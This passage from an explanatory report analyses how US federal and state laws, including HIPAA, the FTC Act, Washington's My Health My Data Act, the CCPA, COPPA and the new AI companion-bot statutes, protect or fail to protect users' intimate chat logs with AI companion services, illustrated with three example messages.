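The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR. How well the law protects a companion user's messages depends on the user's age and state, the size of the operator and the promises it made. Since 2025, states have passed laws on AI companions, but most regulate how the character behaves, and few restrict what the operator does with conversation logs.

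### Medical privacy law

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, to care providers who bill electronically, to the firms that process their claims, and to contractors who handle patient data for any of them. If the user who wrote message B had told a psychiatrist the same thing, HIPAA would normally limit what the psychiatrist could do with it. A companion operator is in none of these groups, so HIPAA doesn't apply to message B in its database. HIPAA would apply if a hospital hired the operator to provide companions for its patients.

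Since 2023, California's medical confidentiality law has treated an app as a healthcare provider if it collects mental health information and markets itself as facilitating mental health services. An app marketed only as a girlfriend doesn't meet that test, even if its users tell it about their depression.

### Broken promises and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It covers all kinds of data, so it applies equally to messages A, B and C.

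In 2023, the FTC brought a case against BetterHelp, an online therapy company that had promised to keep its customers' health data private. According to the FTC, BetterHelp gave email addresses, IP addresses and answers from its sign-up questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. Even the email addresses were sensitive, because they showed who was seeking therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The FTC sent the money to about 800,000 customers, just under $10 each.

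Some companion services are open to the same charge. Replika's App Store listing and privacy policy, for example, contradict each other on whether outsiders receive chats. But an operator whose policy reserves the right to sell chats doesn't break a promise by selling them. The FTC would then have to argue that the sale was unfair, which means proving that it caused substantial harm that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that outweighed any benefit. The FTC made that argument in 2022 against Kochava, a data broker that sold location data that could reveal visits to clinics and shelters, but it has not tested the argument on companion chats. It also can't normally fine a company for a first violation of the Act.

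The Federal Trade Commission can fine companies more than $50,000 per violation of its Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule covers companies outside HIPAA that offer a "personal health record", meaning an electronic health record that can draw on several sources and is mainly for the individual's own use. Amendments in 2024 made clear that this includes many apps for tracking symptoms, mental health or sexual health. A company must tell users within 60 days if someone obtains their data without their authorisation, including when the company itself disclosed it. In the first case under the rule, in 2023, the prescription discount service GoodRx paid $1.5 million for sharing users' health data with advertisers.

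A companion app with a mood tracker that also reads data from the phone's health app could fall under the rule. A romantic chat app probably falls outside it, even if its database is full of messages like B, because coverage depends on what the app is for.

### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers any information linked to a person that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes facts that a company infers from other data. The Act has no minimum company size, so it applies to even the smallest operators.

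Message B clearly qualifies. Without consent, the operator can use it only as needed to provide the service the user asked for. An operator could argue that remembering the user's depression is part of a companion's service, but it would struggle to argue that training a model is. Sharing the message needs separate consent, and selling it needs a signed authorisation that expires after a year. A user can demand deletion, and the operator has to pass the demand on to everyone who received the data. The operator has up to six months to clear its backups.

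The law also covers sexual health, but only information about seeking or receiving sexual health services. Message A therefore falls outside the law unless the operator uses the message to infer a medical condition. Message C also falls outside the law.

Users can sue, which most US privacy laws don't allow. But they have to do so under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which requires an injury to "business or property". Someone who lost a job after an intimate message leaked could meet that test, but someone who was only humiliated probably couldn't.

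### California's privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers all three messages if the operator is a business that has annual revenue above about $26.6 million, that buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 Californians or households, or that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. Sharing here means passing on data for advertising based on people's activity across different services.

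Character.AI probably qualifies on revenue, because its advertising alone was bringing in about $30 million a year by this autumn. Imagime, the small developer of Chattee, would qualify only if it had passed on data about 100,000 Californians. Many small "AI girlfriend" sites are exempt for the same reason.

The act defines sensitive personal information to include data that a business has "collected and analyzed" about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. An operator might argue that it stores message A without analysing it, but that argument would be weak if its software had already turned the message into a line in the memory summary. The act also counts the contents of text messages as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, which an operator can say it is.

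Users have to act to get most of these protections. An operator can use message A for advertising until the user tells it to stop, whereas European law requires explicit consent first. Users can also see their data, have it deleted and refuse its sale. To sell the data of anyone under 16, the operator needs permission from the user, or from a parent if the user is under 13. But under the act, transferring data to whoever takes over the business isn't a sale, so a user's refusal wouldn't stop a deal like Character.AI's.

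Daniel Moreau gets less from the act than the user does. If he lives in California, he can ask the operator what data it holds about him, but his right to deletion covers only data the operator collected from him. Virginia's right to deletion also covers data a company obtained about a person from someone else.

### Sensitive data in other states

About 20 states have broad privacy laws, and most require consent before a company uses sensitive data. Many specify that accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, so the clauses that companion services rely on wouldn't establish it there. States define sensitive data differently, however. Colorado and Connecticut include sex life, which covers messages A and C. Virginia includes health diagnoses and sexual orientation but not sex life, so message A would qualify only if it revealed the user's orientation.

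Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, is stricter. It bans selling sensitive data even with consent and limits the use of such data to what is strictly necessary for the service the person requested. That would make training a model on message A very hard to justify.

Most of these laws exempt small companies. In July 2026, Connecticut removed much of that exemption by extending its law to companies of any size that handle sensitive data, which should cover almost every companion service with users there. Texas exempts small businesses but still requires them to get consent before selling sensitive data. Only state officials can enforce these laws, so users depend on an attorney general to act.

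### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) protects everything a child under 13 types if the operator can link it to the child. The operator needs a parent's consent if the service is aimed at children or if it knows a particular user is under 13.

The FTC tightened its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. Companies can no longer keep children's data indefinitely and must have a written retention policy. They also need separate parental consent before sharing the data with another company, unless doing so is integral to the service. The FTC said that sharing a child's data to train AI isn't integral.

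These rules are much stronger than the protections adults get, but they end when a child turns 13. Character.AI set 13 as its minimum age in the United States, so COPPA probably doesn't cover most of the 2.1 million minors' accounts in its records. It also doesn't cover a child who gives a false birth date unless the operator learns the child's real age.

### Wiretap lawsuits

California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 bans eavesdropping on a conversation without the consent of everyone in it. Users can claim $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss, so a class action by 10,000 people could be worth at least $50 million. Lawyers now use the act against websites and apps.

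An operator can't eavesdrop on a conversation it is part of, so eavesdropping claims are more likely to target the companies it shares data with. In August 2025, a federal jury found Meta liable under the California Invasion of Privacy Act for collecting information that women had entered into Flo, a period-tracking app. A companion app that sent a user's messages to an advertising company would be in much the same position as Flo. But Comeaux and colleagues didn't report trackers receiving chat text, so a plaintiff might have to argue that the name of a character built around a fantasy counts as part of the conversation.

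Model providers receive the text of intimate chats. In February 2025, a federal judge let a similar case proceed against Google, whose AI had listened to customer service calls for other companies. For her, it was enough that Google was capable of using the calls to train its own models. Other judges have treated such a supplier as a tool of the company that hired it unless it actually uses the data for its own purposes. The defendants would also argue that users consented by accepting the privacy policy.

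### Why a leak may not trigger a breach notice

Every state requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches. Legislators wrote these laws to prevent identity theft, and a typical state requires notice when someone obtains a person's name along with a Social Security number, driver's license number or bank details. Many states have added passwords, and some have added medical information.

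A leak of prompts and email addresses, like the one at MyLovely.AI, could fall outside many state breach notification laws if it included no passwords or full names. The Chattee leak included login tokens, which can open an account as a password does, but some states' laws mention only passwords and security questions. Many laws also apply only if someone acquired the data, and nobody has established that anyone acquired data from Imagime's open server.

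In Texas, message B would trigger a notice. The state's definition covers information that identifies a person and relates to their physical or mental health, even without a name or account number. An operator that lost the message along with the user's email address would have 60 days to notify the user. Messages A and C contain nothing about health, so the people who sent them might never hear of the same breach.

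Complying could also intrude on users' privacy. If a million messages were stolen, the operator would have to search them for health details to work out which Texans to notify, and it might examine the chats more thoroughly than the thief did.

### What the companion-chatbot laws require

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four common subjects in the laws: disclosing that the user is talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to signs of suicide, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Chat logs are not among them. Three of the laws were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

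The table separates duties about behaviour from duties about data in six laws, one of which, Utah's, covers only mental health chatbots.

| Law | In force | Duties about behaviour | Duties about data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | AI notice if users could be misled; suicide protocol; annual report on crisis referrals | No personal information in the reports |
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | Suicide protocol; AI notice at the start and every three hours | None |
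| Utah, mental health chatbots | May 2025 | AI notice; labels on advertisements | No sale or sharing of what users type, with exceptions; no use of it to target advertisements |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Time limits, crisis support and safeguards for under-18s | No sale of under-18s' data; limits on other uses; memory off by default; some self-harm records kept for three years |
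| New York, S. 9051-B | January 2027 | Bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors | Limits on using what a minor said earlier; deletion of age-check data |
| Georgia, SB 540 | July 2027 | AI notices; safeguards for minors | Limits on age-check data |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A Californian injured because an operator had no suicide protocol could therefore win damages, but the law provides no remedy if the operator sells message A. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), Oregon's 2026 law has the same minimum, while Washington's has no minimum but lets courts award triple a user's actual losses.

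Two of the laws, New York's and Georgia's, protect age-check data better than they protect adults' conversations. New York requires operators to delete the data immediately after the check. Georgia limits collecting, selling and keeping it, according to *Georgia SB 540*, an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk.

### Utah's protection for therapy-style chats

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) comes closest to treating chat logs as confidential. A chatbot supplier can't sell or share a Utah user's identifiable health information or "user input", meaning anything the user types. If the supplier shares health information with a contractor to make the chatbot work, both companies must follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as if they were a hospital and its contractor.

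The exception for contractors mentions health information but not other user input. Read literally, it would let a supplier send message B to its model provider but not message A. A court would probably avoid that odd result, perhaps by treating the contractor as part of the supplier's service.

The law covers a chatbot only if it holds therapy-like conversations and either its supplier presents it as mental health help or a reasonable person would take it for that. The companies behind Replika and Nomi could argue that their chatbots offer company, not treatment. The therapist character that promised testers privacy on Character.AI is a harder case, because a reasonable person might take it for mental health help. The maximum fine is $2,500 per violation, and the law doesn't give users a right to sue.

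### Adam's Law and New York's memory limit

California's second companion law, Adam's Law, has the most detailed data rules of any US law on companions, but they cover only users under 18. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September. From July 2027, an operator can't sell personal information that a child gives a companion, and can use or share it only to provide or maintain the service the child requested, to protect safety and security, or to comply with the law and defend itself in court. An operator might claim that training its model "maintains" the service, and the courts may have to decide whether it does.

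The sale ban has no stated exception for selling the whole company. A court could apply the exception in the state's privacy act, but if it didn't, a future operator in Character.AI's position couldn't transfer minors' chats.

The law also requires operators to keep some logs longer. If an operator warns a parent that a child is in danger of suicide or self-harm, or learns that a child has died or been seriously hurt because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant chats for at least three years. That would help a family whose lawyer might otherwise contact the operator after the logs had expired. But a child's most painful messages also stay on the server, and the child can't have the account deleted during that time.

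Enforcement is weaker for data than for chatbot behaviour. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over missing safeguards, such as the crisis protocol or the memory settings, but not over the sale of their chats. Only public prosecutors can act on those sales, and the penalty is up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation.

Adults benefit only incidentally from the protections for minors. Eichen and Leong (2026), of the law firm ZwillGen, explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine every user's age or apply those protections to everyone. An operator that chose the second option would have to stop selling adults' chats as well as minors'. An adults-only service such as Replika has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but the data rules don't apply to it.

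New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, takes a different approach to memory. With a minor, a companion can't use information about the user's health or personal matters that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a 15-year-old sent message B on Monday night, the character couldn't bring up the depression on Tuesday evening. The operator could still keep the message for years, though, because the rule doesn't limit what the company stores. Turning off memory under Adam's Law doesn't erase the log either.

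New York's penalties may protect privacy more than its memory rule does. The attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The FTC has obtained orders to destroy models, including one against WW International, but a state law explicitly authorising this for AI companions is new.

### The FTC's inquiry and what followed

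On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about AI companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Most of the questions concerned harm to children and teenagers, but some asked how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. The orders did not cover Luka, which makes Replika, or any of the small services.

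The inquiry has not led to any publicly known report or case. Such studies are slow, and the FTC took nearly four years to report on a similar one about social media. In autumn 2026, the FTC began a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over AI risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

State officials have been more active, though mainly on children's safety. Two weeks before the FTC's inquiry, 44 attorneys general wrote to 11 companies, including Luka and Character Technologies, warning that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly hurting children and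 deceiving adults. The main state actions over companion chats themselves are Kentucky's suit against Character.AI and the objections to that company's sale.

### Bills in Congress

By late August 2026, the House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). None of the three bills, which are mainly about minors, had become law. The KIDS Act would also require chatbots to remind users every three hours that the chatbot isn't human.

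The committee's version of the KIDS Act would override state laws on the subjects it covers, which was one of the Democrats' main objections. The effect on chat logs would depend on how broadly courts read those subjects. If courts decided that a federal rule about notices displaced everything states require of companions, minors in California could lose the sale ban in Adam's Law, while a narrow reading would leave the ban in place.

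President Donald Trump has also tried to restrain the states by executive order. The order told officials to identify "burdensome" state AI laws and refer them to a Justice Department task force, but it exempted child safety protections, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. Still, a state law protecting adults' chats would be more open to challenge under the order than one protecting only children's. Thirty-six attorneys general have urged Congress not to override state AI laws.

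### The case for new rules

One proposal is a duty of confidentiality like the one doctors and therapists owe. It would apply whatever the operator's policy permitted, so it would fix the main weakness of the FTC's power over deception. It wouldn't create a legal privilege, so a court could still order disclosure. Utah's law shows that legislators can write something like this for AI, but that law covers only chatbots that seem like therapists, and Message B is just as sensitive when the user sends it to a character that plays a girlfriend.

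A ban on selling chats would be simpler. Maryland already bans the sale of sensitive data, and Adam's Law will do so for minors' companion chats. To affect a case like Character.AI's, the ban would also have to cover the sale of the company, perhaps by letting chats transfer only for users who agree. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called that sale possibly the "biggest nightmare scenario", in a quotation that EPIC republished. Banning ordinary sales of chats would cost a subscription-funded operator little, but restricting their transfer in a company sale could reduce the amount creditors receive.

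The third proposal would require police to get a warrant for chats. Congress could settle the uncertainty over the Stored Communications Act by naming AI conversations in it. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2015 already requires California police to get a warrant for messages held by services that transmit or store them. That probably includes companion services, but the act doesn't bind federal agents. A warrant rule would cost operators almost nothing, since OpenAI already asks for warrants. It would help most at small companies that might otherwise give logs to any officer who asked.

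### The case against

Cost is a serious objection to regulation in a market full of tiny companies. An analysis for the California Legislature couldn't estimate how many operators work in the state. Rules that only a large company can afford might leave users with fewer services or drive them to foreign ones that ignore the law. Legislators can limit the problem with exemptions like the one in Adam's Law, which exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from its audits until 2032. That probably covers every company that offers only companions. Companies can also save money by keeping fewer logs.

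Privacy rules can also conflict with safety rules. All 12 state companion laws require operators to detect signs of suicide, which means scanning intimate conversations. Adam's Law will require operators to keep some of those chats for at least three years. A badly written duty of confidentiality could also stop an operator from warning anyone about a planned murder. Therapists already work under a duty that has exceptions for serious threats, and a law could allow software to scan messages without letting the operator keep them or use them for anything else.

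Most of the new protections for minors depend on age checks, which create another risk. The CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, opposed Georgia's law, arguing in part that identity documents and face scans attract thieves. New York requires prompt deletion of the data and at least one method that doesn't rely on a government ID, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. This reduces the risk, provided operators and their outside vendors actually delete the data.

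Opponents of new rules can also argue that existing law is enough. Lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* point out that states can already use their consumer protection and privacy laws against chatbot companies. The BetterHelp case shows that such powers work when a company breaks a clear promise, but they work much less well against companies whose policies permit nearly everything, as those of several companion services do. If the 42 attorneys general persuade the bankruptcy judge that existing state law bars the sale of Character.AI's sensitive chats, the argument against new rules will be much stronger.

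### The three messages under each law

The table assumes that the user is an adult living in the state listed and that the operator meets the law's size thresholds. "Covered" means that the law restricts what the operator does with the message or requires a notice if the message leaks.

| Law | A: fantasy | B: depression and HIV | C: affair | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Applies if a healthcare provider hires the operator |
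| FTC Act | Perhaps covered | Perhaps covered | Perhaps covered | A broken promise or an unfair practice |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | Not covered | Perhaps covered | Not covered | Whether the app is a health tool |
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Whether the message identifies a person's health |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Covered | Covered | Covered | The user has to opt out |
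| Colorado and Connecticut privacy laws | Covered | Covered | Covered | The operator has to get consent |
| Virginia privacy law | Perhaps covered | Covered | Perhaps covered | Whether A or C reveals sexual orientation |
| Maryland privacy law | Covered | Covered | Covered | Sale banned even with consent |
| COPPA | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covers all three if the user is under 13 |
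| California wiretap law | Perhaps covered | Perhaps covered | Perhaps covered | Whether an outside company reads the text |
| Texas breach-notification law | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Whether the leak identifies the user |
| Utah mental health chatbot law | Perhaps covered | Perhaps covered | Perhaps covered | Whether the character seems to offer therapy |
| California SB 243 and New York's 2025 law | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No rules on logs |
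| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Perhaps covered | Perhaps covered | Perhaps covered | Whether the operator applies minors' protections to everyone |
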